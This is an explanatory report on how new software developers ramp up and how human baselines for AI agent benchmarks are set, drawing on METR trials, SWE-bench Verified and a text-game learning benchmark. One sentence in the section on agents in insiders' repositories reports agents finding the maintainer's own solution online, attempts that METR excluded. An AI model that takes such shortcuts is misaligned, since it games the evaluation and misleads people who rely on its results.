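Ramp-up is harder to measure for software developers than in a call centre, where new and experienced workers take the same kinds of calls many times a day. Developers seldom do the same task twice, and each task takes much longer. Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, interviewed 32 Microsoft developers who had recently joined a team and 15 managers who had recently received a new developer. A typical task there took one to four weeks, so a newcomer working on one task at a time would finish between 6 and 26 in half a year, which gives very few points for a learning curve.

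Newcomers also do different work from their colleagues. Twelve of the 15 managers started new developers on simple tasks, such as small bug fixes, and made the tasks more complex over time. In a follow-up survey, 86% of managers said they did this with junior developers and 49% with senior ones. The number of tasks a newcomer finishes therefore depends partly on the manager. It could fall as the newcomer improves, if a month of small fixes is followed by a month spent on one large feature.

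Other newcomers begin with loosely defined problems, such as a prototype of a new tool. Six of the 32 developers started this way, and at least two had not delivered their task by the time they were interviewed. One felt under pressure because colleagues were delivering more often. Counting finished tasks would give these two a score of zero, regardless of how much they had learned.

Counting smaller units of work, such as commits, doesn't solve the problem. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves to the project's history. Zhou and Mockus (2014), in *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data*, point out that some developers commit only after a complete test, while others commit as they go. Developers might therefore record the same repair as one commit or as twenty. A newcomer who picks up the team's habit of frequent commits would seem more productive without doing more work.

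Large differences between developers also make it harder to compare newcomers with veterans. In a 2012 study that covered 12 years and almost 200 programmers at one company, Bryan found that the most productive quarter of programmers completed 77% of the tasks. If a firm compares one newcomer with one veteran, the result may reflect differences between the two people more than ramp-up.

### From the first fix to full output

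Newcomers can make a first contribution within their first week. Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues (2010), in *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, interviewed 18 people who had joined 18 projects at IBM. One submitted a bug fix at the end of his first day. Another did so in his first week, although he had never used the programming language or the development environment (the programs for writing, building and testing the code).

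But some of the 18 waited between one week and two months for a working development environment. They needed login details or permission to buy software, or they followed badly outdated installation instructions. Developers quoted in DX's *Reducing Onboarding Time* describe similar obstacles, including scattered documents and uncertainty about which permissions to request. A long wait for a first contribution may therefore have little to do with how fast someone learns.

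Estimates of how long new hires take to become fully productive depend on what counts as fully productive. New hires often take several weeks to become as productive as existing employees, according to Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017), in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*. The managers in Ju and colleagues' study had longer timetables, and ten of the 15 treated independence as the final test. One manager expected newcomers to learn the tools and source code in the first week and the customer's point of view in the second, to design something or add a feature thoughtfully after three or four months, and to work independently after six. Another allowed three to nine months to become an expert in one part of the product. These timetables are expectations rather than measurements.

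The clearest evidence on plateaus comes from a 2010 study by Zhou and Mockus, who counted the tasks that developers completed each month. In three small and medium-sized projects, this number rose with time on the project and levelled off within a few months. In a large project, this took up to 12 months. When they adjusted for task difficulty, however, productivity kept rising throughout the three years of records.

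The table gives the example of a hypothetical developer for whom both results are true. It measures the difficulty of her tasks by the hours an experienced colleague would need.

| Month on the project | Tasks finished | Average difficulty (colleague's hours) | Month's output (colleague's hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| 36 | 10 | 12 | 120 |

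The number of tasks a new developer completes levels off by her sixth month, but the amount of work in those tasks is then half of what it will be after three years.

Zhou and Mockus also rated how central each task was to its project, based on its importance to customers, the whole system, the team and future work. Centrality rose at a roughly steady rate over the three years. Some of this rise presumably reflects trust, since managers may keep the most important work for people they know well. Trust is a weaker explanation for the rise in difficulty-adjusted productivity, because a developer who receives harder tasks still has to finish them. This second rise could be partly due to selection, if weaker developers left, as in the personnel records.

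In their later paper, Zhou and Mockus summarise the result by saying that developers take three years to become fluent at central tasks in a big project. It could take longer, since the records covered only three years and productivity was still rising at the end. They also warn that findings about software teams often differ between projects. The times at which the task counts levelled off are therefore a rough guide at best.

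### Watching and interviewing newcomers

The other main studies did not track output over time, so they can't show whether or when it levels off. But they help explain why ramp-up takes so long.

Sim and Holt (1998), in *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects*, compared joining a software team to moving to a new country, where an immigrant must learn the job, the local customs and sometimes a new language. They interviewed four recently hired developers and found seven patterns. One was that mentoring helped newcomers effectively but took up much of the mentors' time. A newcomer's output doesn't reflect this lost time, which can be enough to slow down the whole team. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, added programmers to a project that was behind schedule and later concluded that this had delayed it further.

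Three of the four newcomers started with the details of the code and did better than the fourth, who tried to understand the overall design first. Four people are too few to establish a rule, and Dagenais and colleagues found a slightly different order at IBM. The newcomers who started most efficiently there had first received an overview of the product and the team, and then worked on small tasks such as simple bugs.

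An overview can also come too early. One of the IBM developers thought someone might have explained the architecture (the overall structure of the software) very well on his first day, but he had nothing to connect it to and would have preferred to hear it a week or two later. Another attended many architecture meetings at the start and could watch recordings afterwards, but by the time he knew what to ask, some of the people who could have answered had moved to another project.

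Begel and Simon (2008), in *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, observed eight recent graduates in their first six months at Microsoft for a total of 85 hours, or about 11 hours each. The graduates could program and write design specifications, and they had ways of persisting with a problem. Begel and Simon sorted the reasons the graduates got stuck into five categories: communication, collaboration, technical matters, cognition and orientation.

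Begel and Simon report in their chapter of *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010) that most of the graduates spent a large part of their time on communication, including meetings, asking for help, giving it, and finding the right person. They also read far more code than they wrote, according to notes on a talk by Begel, *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008). When they dealt with bugs, they spent much more time reproducing, reporting and sorting them than finding the faulty code. A benchmark that times people repairing a well-described bug therefore leaves out much of these newcomers' work.

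The graduates often did not realise they were stuck, or insisted on finding the answer alone, sometimes to prove themselves to their managers. Dagenais and colleagues saw the same problem in experienced developers, who could stay stuck for a few hours or even days if nobody checked on their progress. On teams with a daily meeting, they were rarely stuck for more than a day. Ramp-up therefore depends on how quickly help arrives as well as how quickly the newcomer learns.

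### What newcomers have to learn

Dagenais and colleagues tried to study only how developers learn a new project, so they chose mostly experienced developers who had recently joined one already in progress. New graduates would also have been learning how to work in a company. After four interviews, the researchers stopped looking for people new to IBM, because those people talked mainly about the organisation. Each participant drew a sketch that could introduce a similar developer to the project, then explained it in a one-hour interview.

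This design nearly separates context from practice. All 18 developers had to learn about the technologies in their project, such as its programming languages and code libraries. Their earlier experience generally made this fairly easy, and only one mentioned needing a course. They had much more trouble learning knowledge specific to the project.

The table lists the main things the IBM newcomers had to learn and where they found them.

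| What they had to learn | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code structure | How a change to one component affects the running product | Partly files. Newcomers searched the code for examples, but documentation was often missing, so they also asked colleagues and experimented |
| Tools | How to install the development environment and build the product | Files, if the instructions were current. Otherwise a colleague, or trial and error |
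| Unwritten conventions | Which testing tools to use for each part of the system, and who reviews the changes | Mostly people, during the first few tasks |
| Reasons for past decisions | Why the product behaves in a way that looks like a bug | Files, if the team kept detailed records of bugs and changes. Otherwise people |
| Whom to ask | Who understands the architecture and who only knows the programming language | People, often by noticing who answered which questions in meetings |
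| Who else uses the code | Which other teams' components depend on a function | People, even though software tools can trace such links |

In the example about past decisions, a developer was working on a bug report when a colleague told him that the bug was intentional. The team had built the feature that way to comply with a standard. Someone who knew only the code could have changed it and broken the product's compliance. A good record of past bugs can explain such decisions, but some teams' entries said little more than "Bug Fixed".

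The last row shows why having access to a file is not always enough. Earlier research had found that developers could answer "When is this method called?" entirely with software tools. The IBM newcomers still had to ask someone, because they did not know which components outside their own project to check. Similarly, a newcomer can read a document without knowing that it is out of date. One developer dealt with an old tutorial by searching the project's history for the versions of the code it described.

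Asking the wrong person also wastes time. One participant said he would lose an hour explaining what he needed if he took an architecture question to someone who was simply experienced in Java. On this project, knowing whom to ask could save more time than knowing Java better.

Documentation and colleagues were both important at Microsoft too. In Ju and colleagues' survey, 90% of respondents agreed that complete, clear and up-to-date documentation helps newcomers learn, and 98% agreed that a safe environment for asking questions does. Only 12% of the developers contacted replied, so these figures may not represent those who didn't. In the interviews, 14 of the 18 developers who had a mentor or "onboarding buddy" found that person helpful.

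Newcomers don't need to learn everything in the table before they become useful. One IBM developer said, "I think I know, maybe five percent of the product," but he knew where to look when he had a bug and where to add a new feature. This may be why task counts level off so early. A developer who knows how to find things can complete ordinary tasks at a steady rate, while harder and more central tasks may require knowing more of the product.

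### Help from AI assistants

Judging by the table, an AI assistant could shorten parts of this process. One that can search the code and the record of past bugs might explain a component or find the change that fixed a similar fault. People who are reluctant to interrupt a colleague could ask it instead. But it can't retrieve a reason that nobody wrote down, and it could pass on outdated installation instructions, as a colleague's old document does.

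An assistant could also reduce how much newcomers learn. In a study of three mentors and their apprentices, Berlin found that the mentors answered more than the apprentices had asked. One IBM developer who visited colleagues' offices to ask about useful books also looked at what was on their shelves. Another preferred to struggle with a question for a while before asking anyone, because the attempt taught him something even when it failed. A newcomer who takes every question to an assistant may finish the task sooner but miss much of this learning.

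Software industry data show how hard it is to tell which effect is larger. In *Does tenure change how developers benefit from AI tools?*, DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, analyses data from 16,301 developers at companies with more than 500 engineers. Among developers who did not use AI, those hired before 2024 completed more pull requests per week than recent hires.

Even this simple pattern is weak evidence about ramp-up, since weaker developers may have left and so be missing from the longer-serving group. Adding AI to the comparison creates further problems, because developers who choose to use AI heavily may differ from those who don't, and an assistant may change the size of pull requests as well as the amount of work done. If a newcomer goes from two large pull requests a week to four small ones, the count doubles even if the amount of work is the same.

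A trial could avoid most of these problems by giving the assistant to a random half of a company's new developers. It would need to record how long each developer takes to make a first accepted change, and how well each works some months later with the assistant switched off. The outages at the customer-support company provided a rough version of the second measurement. For developers, the later task should come from the project they joined, because a general programming exercise would measure their coding skill but not their knowledge of the project.

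## Timed comparisons of project insiders and outside contractors

Studies of new developers describe what newcomers lack, but not how much longer a given task takes them as a result. Measuring that requires an insider and an outsider of similar general skill to attempt the same task. METR did this for a few repairs in its own code repository, to check the human completion times used in its time-horizon estimates.

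### How METR times people

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks to estimate time horizons. Sixty-six take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and METR staff set the times for them. The other 104 take from a minute to 30 hours, and outside contractors attempted most of them. One nine-minute task is to fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it.

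The contractors work on the same computer platform as the agents, and METR records their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. Seven machine-learning research tasks instead have a fixed length of eight hours, and people try to get the best score they can in that time.

The bonuses encourage speed, but they also encourage people to guess or give up early and move to a task where they expect to earn more. Of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded, and METR leaves out the failures when it calculates a task's length. If two people finish in an hour and a third gives up after four, the task counts as one hour long. Kwa and colleagues left out failures because people often failed for lack of the right expertise or seemed to have got bored or been interrupted. They accept that this probably makes the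 hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

Kwa and colleagues applied their own formula to the contractors and got a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a typical contractor would complete "a task that takes a human four hours" in four hours, since many would not complete it at all.

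The choice of average matters less. METR uses the geometric mean because people's times on a task are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a few very slow attempts. In a METR note of January 2026, one of the study's main authors estimates that ordinary means would make all the human times about 25% longer. A colleague's more serious concern, also reported in the note, is that most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measured speed of recent progress.

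METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how the contractors spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time relearning things they had presumably once known, such as how to forward a network port. Someone who did the same kind of work every day would save much of that time, even in an unfamiliar project.

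### Five issues in METR's own repository

METR designs its benchmark tasks to need little context, so results on them can't show how much context helps. To measure this, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests for a fix or an improvement) from the repository they used for their data analysis. They split one into two because its description covered two unrelated jobs. The issues were real work that METR's staff had to do anyway, and they had not appeared in any model's training data.

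Maintainers graded each solution as they would a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into the project. A score of 1 meant they could merge the solution as it was, 0.75 meant it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first, and 0 meant it needed a fundamental rewrite. The last three columns of the table give the agents' average scores over 5 to 12 attempts.

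| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Slowdown factor | Contractor's score | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: create a missing folder | 5 | 81 | 16 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 8: reweight the runs | 20 | 113 | 6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 | No attempt timed | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 (slightly different version) | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
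| 10 | 20 | No attempt timed | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11: add comments to ten files | 5 | 93 | 19 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors spent 356 minutes on four issues that took the maintainers 35 minutes, about ten times as long. They took 64 to 93 minutes longer on each issue, which looks more like a fixed amount of time to get started than a constant multiple of the maintainers' time.

Two of the issues show where the time may have gone. The full description of issue 8 was "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data. One contractor asked, "what is bootstrapping again?" Even someone who knew the method would have had to find the relevant code and work out which weights the team wanted. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer already knew what the files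 did, but a newcomer presumably had to read them first.

### Whether agents resemble contractors

The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all current models in 2024. The agents' 50% time horizons were about 9, 29 and 39 minutes on METR's benchmark, where most of the human times came from contractors. Kwa and colleagues found that the agents' results on the repository issues were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

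The table allows a rough check of this. Maintainers needed no more than 20 minutes for any of the four issues that both groups attempted. If those times measured the difficulty, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 should have succeeded more than half the time on all four, but their average scores were 0.36 and 0.43. The contractors needed 69 to 113 minutes, well beyond both agents' horizons, so by that measure the agents should have succeeded less than half the time, as they apparently did. Both agents also did best on the two issues that contractors finished fastest. The maintainers' times couldn't have predicted this, because three of the four were identical.

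Contractors and agents did not necessarily struggle for the same reasons. The models knew the tools that puzzled the contractors but still failed issue 11 in about 30 attempts. Another experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows that removing information can slow people down but help an agent. People and agents had to find a fact in a collection of documents. The researchers then replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and no longer specified which report to look in. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly that phrase, found nothing because the file used the phrase "ARA report", and guessed. When the question didn't name the report, o1 searched more broadly.

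The fit between agents and contractors may also not hold for later models. METR's January 2026 note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. At the central estimate, the model should succeed more than half the time on all four issues, whether their length is measured by insiders' or contractors' times. Researchers would now need much longer issues to tell which times better predict agents' success.

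### How far to trust the slowdown factor

Four pairs of times are too few for a reliable estimate, especially since one person's time can be far from typical. The contractor who spent 113 minutes on issue 8 produced a fix that still needed changes, so the factor of 6 is too low for a finished repair. The contractor's task also differed slightly from the insider's in the second part of issue 9.

The larger problem is that each factor mixes the effects of missing context and missing practice. To separate the two, METR would need a third group of people who use the same tools on other projects. Their times would show how much of the gap comes from not knowing the project.

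A maintainer who wrote an issue, or the faulty code behind it, may also have partly solved the problem before starting to record time. The slowdown factor would then compare the contractor's whole repair with only the last part of the maintainer's. This would matter most for the five-minute fixes, where counting ten unrecorded minutes of earlier thought would cut a factor of 16 to about 5.

The gap was also much smaller for grading solutions, which took contractors an average of 8 minutes and maintainers 3.5, a slowdown factor of about 2.3. The contractors' grades were less consistent, with correlations of 50% to 60%, compared with 88% to 91% for maintainers. A factor measured on repairs therefore doesn't apply to reviewing, and probably doesn't apply to other kinds of work either. The experiment supports the conclusion that insiders are several times faster on small repairs in an unusual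 codebase, but not that they are ten times faster in general.

### The engineer behind SWE-bench Verified

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI asked annotators to estimate how long an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write the code. The estimate excludes those first few hours. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that 93 software developers did the annotation, with three reviewing each task.

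The annotators estimated that 39% of the repairs would take under 15 minutes and 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the benchmark. They expected only three to take more than four hours.

These are guesses about an imagined engineer, and Kwa and colleagues tested some of them with real contractors. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. That is about eight times the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues used as the typical time for this group, and about twice the group's 15-minute upper limit. But two tasks estimated at one to four hours took contractors about 132 minutes, close to the typical estimate of 120.

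One would expect this pattern if getting to know a codebase adds about as much time to a short repair as to a long one. The evidence is weak, since it comes from six tasks and the annotators may have been too optimistic about the small ones. An engineer who has spent a few hours in the code could also run into the same obstacles as a contractor.

An error that affects only the easy tasks also changes the apparent speed of progress. With the annotators' times, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. For the more capable o1, the figures were 51 and 39 minutes. The gap between the two models was therefore larger on SWE-bench Verified, which made progress appear faster. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, while those on METR's tasks doubled about every 143 days over 2024. Kwa and colleagues think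 that underestimated times for the easy tasks explain at least part of the difference.

Descriptions of the reference engineer have also changed. Epoch AI says the estimates are times for an engineer "familiar with the codebase", and Kwa and colleagues say in one passage that the estimates are meant to represent a maintainer with a lot of context. A few hours of reading would not give anyone a maintainer's knowledge of past bugs and unwritten conventions. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because they increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training, but any successor will still have to define the human it uses for comparison.

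### Insiders who work with AI

If insiders are so much faster than outsiders, an AI tool that lacks their context may not help them much. The maintainer who could create the missing folder in five minutes would have to describe the problem, wait and then check the result. METR's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to grade a solution, so the tool could save very little time on a fix like this.

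*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI tools with project insiders. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits. It paid them $150 an hour to work through 246 real issues, which took two hours on average. The developers first described each issue and predicted how long it would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

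The main result was the percentage change in working time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The trial found that AI slowed these developers down. *S* was 19%, so an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the issues assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' advance predictions to correct for this.

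Familiarity seems to explain part of the slowdown. For the second half of the issues, developers rated in advance their experience with that type of task, from 1 (none) to 5 (expert). AI slowed them more on issues rated 4 or 5, and on issues where they expected to need little documentation. One developer, using a Git feature for the first time, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said an agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

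The developers also described context that the tools lacked. One compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make a change. Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, and found it very hard to give the model this kind of knowledge. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and identified five as likely: the developers' familiarity with the repositories, their undocumented knowledge, their excessive optimism about AI, the size of the repositories and the unreliability of the AI. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any single cause.

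Fewer than half of the developers had tried Cursor before, but Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, and developers with earlier experience of Cursor had a similar slowdown. There is therefore little sign that the developers were also slow because they were still learning the tool, though much longer practice could still help.

No outsiders took part in the trial, so it doesn't measure a slowdown factor. Its evidence on context is indirect, because the developers all knew their repositories well and rated their familiarity with a type of task rather than with a repository. A high rating could reflect general expertise, such as skill at writing tests, which would also make AI less useful.

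### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, AI now reduced working time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

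METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably made this problem worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided issues that could take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

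Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change its result a lot. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, the true average saving is 26%, but a trial without the last two would show 10%. METR therefore thinks the real benefit was probably larger than its estimates. It also found time harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

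The follow-up doesn't settle the role of familiarity either. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, where the first trial suggests AI should help more. But the estimated gain was larger for the ten original developers. The confidence intervals overlap so much, and the selection problems are so serious, that this is at most a reason not to assume the first trial's explanation still holds. METR bases its view that AI now speeds up developers more than it did in early 2025 largely on conversations with participants.

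### Agents alone in the insiders' repositories

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, tests what an agent can do in the same kind of repository without a developer's help. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 issues from two repositories from the first trial. Maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR set up the software in advance, so the agent skipped the installation work that a newcomer would have to do.

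The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had incomplete documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken for a whole issue. The reviewers were not the original maintainers, and METR describes these estimates as very rough.

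This result complicates the claim that agents' success follows contractors' times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of issues that average 1.3 hours of maintainers' time, which is about what one would expect from its horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark. If contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, as in METR's own repository, the average issue would take them 6 to 23 hours. An agent whose success followed contractors' times should then have passed the tests on very few issues.

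The grading may explain part of the difference. METR's maintainers graded the earlier solutions by hand, and by that standard the agent failed here too. Contractors may also lose proportionally less time on issues that take an insider more than an hour, as the small check of SWE-bench Verified suggests. These repositories may also leave less context unwritten. Their developers discuss everything in public, and METR judged that the issues needed no private knowledge. METR excluded a few attempts in which the agent found the maintainer's own solution online.

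If the last explanation is right, the agent had access to the information it needed to avoid many of its mistakes. The projects' visible standards called for documentation and tests, and a careful newcomer could have learned this from earlier pull requests. Better instructions might then correct the agent's failure, which differs from a contractor's ignorance of facts that only colleagues know. METR suggests that project-specific prompts with good examples could narrow the gap.

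### What a "two-hour task" means

METR means two hours of a newcomer's time, but its current page on time horizons also defines a task's length by how long it takes "a human expert", which could easily suggest an insider. METR says there that its human times are probably longer than experts would need in their everyday work, which they know far better. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

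In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale argues that this qualification doesn't go far enough. Most software development depends on context, so forecasts of when agents could take over programming jobs should compare agents with people who have that context. METR's remedy is to choose tasks that need little context. On this view, that makes the comparison fairer but removes the part of the work where people have the greatest advantage. The blogger recommends using tasks that require as much context as an ordinary job, and baseliners who already have it.

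The objection holds for jobs, but a contractor is still a sensible comparison for some purposes. When a company is choosing between an agent and a contractor for a one-off repair, neither knows the project, so the contractor's time is the relevant baseline. Comparing people and agents who have the same information is also a better way to measure their general skill.

Insiders' times would also be harder to collect. METR's study used over 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and several contractors could attempt the same task. But a project may have only one or two people who know a piece of code well, and each can solve an issue for the first time only once. METR's first developer trial collected insiders' times by timing developers on work they had to do anyway, but this gave only one time for each issue.

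### Standards for reporting human baselines

Readers of a benchmark can make these distinctions only if its developers say who the humans were. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that many comparisons of AI with people lack this kind of detail and offer a checklist for reporting it. An earlier workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, reviewed 113 human baselines and found shortcomings in their methods.

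*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a more specific standard for tests of what AI models know about chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what they scored, what resources they could use, and how the human and AI tests differed. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all.

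Qualifications alone would not distinguish an insider from a contractor. The two people who fixed the missing folder in 5 and 81 minutes could have had the same degree and years in the profession. For tasks set in an existing project, benchmark developers would also need to report how long each person had worked on that project and whether they had seen the problem before. The recorded time is also hard to interpret unless developers report whether it includes reading the instructions and setting up the software.

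## Measured learning curves of agents, with and without human players

A benchmark time, such as the contractor's 81 minutes on the missing folder, is a single point on one person's learning curve. To compare how people and agents improve, researchers need a task that is new to both and a score for each of several attempts. Li and colleagues did this with Learn2Play Bench, a set of text games they invented with hidden rules.

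The benchmark has 20 games. Players get ten episodes in each of the five hardest and five in each of the others. They know the goal but not the rules. At every step they read a description of the situation, choose from a list of actions and read the result. In one game, the player picks dishes for a king and must work out his tastes from what he accepts and refuses.

Between 21 and 30 paid college students played each game, with extra rewards for the highest scores. They had the same interface as the agents but could not use AI tools or write code. The best agents wrote programs when playing a game about predicting a machine's outputs.

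Li and colleagues convert each score to a percentage of a reference value, which in most games is the best possible score, because a perfect score is 7 in one game and 791 in another. The five hardest games count three times as much as the others. Agents play each game in three trials and start each trial with no memory of the others. An agent's best score is the average of its highest scores in the three trials. The gain compares the last two episodes with the first two, or the last three with the first three in the ten-episode games. The slope is in points per episode.

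In the table, OpenCode is an open-source harness for coding agents.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Kimi K3, no memory between episodes | 54.7 | 31.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
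| Claude Opus 5, no memory between episodes | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Top three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 5.54 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

The agents without memory are a useful control because they cannot learn from one episode to the next. As expected, Kimi K3's gain was close to zero. Opus 5 fell by 5.1 points, which must be due to chance or to differences between versions of a game, so a gain of only a few points is weak evidence of learning.

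### Top students and average students

Li and colleagues conclude that the top human players outscore every agent. The top students' best score was 2.5 points higher than the best agent's, but that agent's results had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between trials. For each game, they picked whichever student had the highest single score, so the "top student" row combines scores from more than one student, possibly as many as 20. They chose the top three and top five in the same way.

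This kind of selection can produce a high score from luck alone. Suppose 25 equally able students play a game, and chance spreads their best scores around an average of 44 with a standard deviation of 15. The highest score will average about 73. The selection probably inflates the slopes too. Scores tend to rise with practice, so a lucky episode is more likely to set a student's record late in the series than early. The agents' figures, by contrast, average good and bad trials together.

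The results look very different against the average of all the students, which Li and colleagues give in an appendix. Of the 31 combinations of model and harness or memory method, 30 had a higher best score than the average student, including every combination without memory. Ten of the 11 models in OpenCode also had a larger gain than the average student.

Opus 5 without memory averaged 36.6, compared with 31.2 for the students. If the students improved at a steady rate, a gain of 10.4 would take their average from about 26 in the early episodes to about 36 in the late ones, roughly level with this agent.

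The student average probably reflects effort as well as ability, since the extra rewards went only to the highest scorers. In the game about predicting a machine, players can test it before they answer. Of the two students with the highest scores, one made 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests over the five episodes, and the other made 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. The records don't show whether they tested less because they had become confident, frustrated or bored.

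### Exploration and recovery

Li and colleagues suggest that the best students did well because they tried more varied approaches. To check this, they measured how similar each player's actions were in consecutive episodes. If two episodes have ten actions each, and six of the actions in each fall in matching runs, the similarity is 0.6. Similarity averaged 0.54 for the top three students in each game and 0.66 for agents.

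After their score fell, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), and the agents did so 52 times out of 238 (22%).

This is weak evidence that people in general explore more or recover better. The students were included because they had reached high scores, so they would be expected to set more personal bests. The agents were six versions of Opus 5, one without memory, and none ran in Claude Code or OpenCode, where Opus 5 learned best. The comparison also covers only the ten games that stay the same in every episode. With only 39 cases for the students, chance could easily explain the difference in recovery.

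Individual records do show agents that stopped exploring too early. In a game about combining gems, an Opus 5 agent failed at one combination, wrote that it should never combine gems of that level, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points. In another game, an agent knew which guests could not stay in which rooms of a haunted inn, but it filled the rooms without planning ahead and had no safe room left for the last guest. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for the difficult guests.

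The way an agent stores its experience can make early mistakes last longer. The simplest method that Li and colleagues tested puts the complete record of earlier episodes into the prompt. Others have the model turn that record into lessons, workflows or new instructions. The complete record produced the largest average gain across three models, 11.4 points, although one method based on written lessons reached a slightly higher best score. The complete record also lets the model reconsider a wrong conclusion using the original evidence, which may be lost when the agent stores only a written rule.

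The harness made a bigger difference than the memory method. Opus 5 gained at most 12.3 points with these memory methods, but 21.3 in OpenCode and 27.1 in Claude Code. Both harnesses let the model decide when to look back at old results or run a calculation, instead of following a fixed routine.

### When the game changes

Ten of the games change between episodes but keep their underlying rules. Li and colleagues also compared agents' slopes in these games with their slopes when the same version repeated ten times. Logan and Klapp used a similar test to find out whether people who had practised alphabet equations had learned a method or only the answers.

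| Model in OpenCode | Slope, same version repeated | Slope, changing versions |
|---|---|---|
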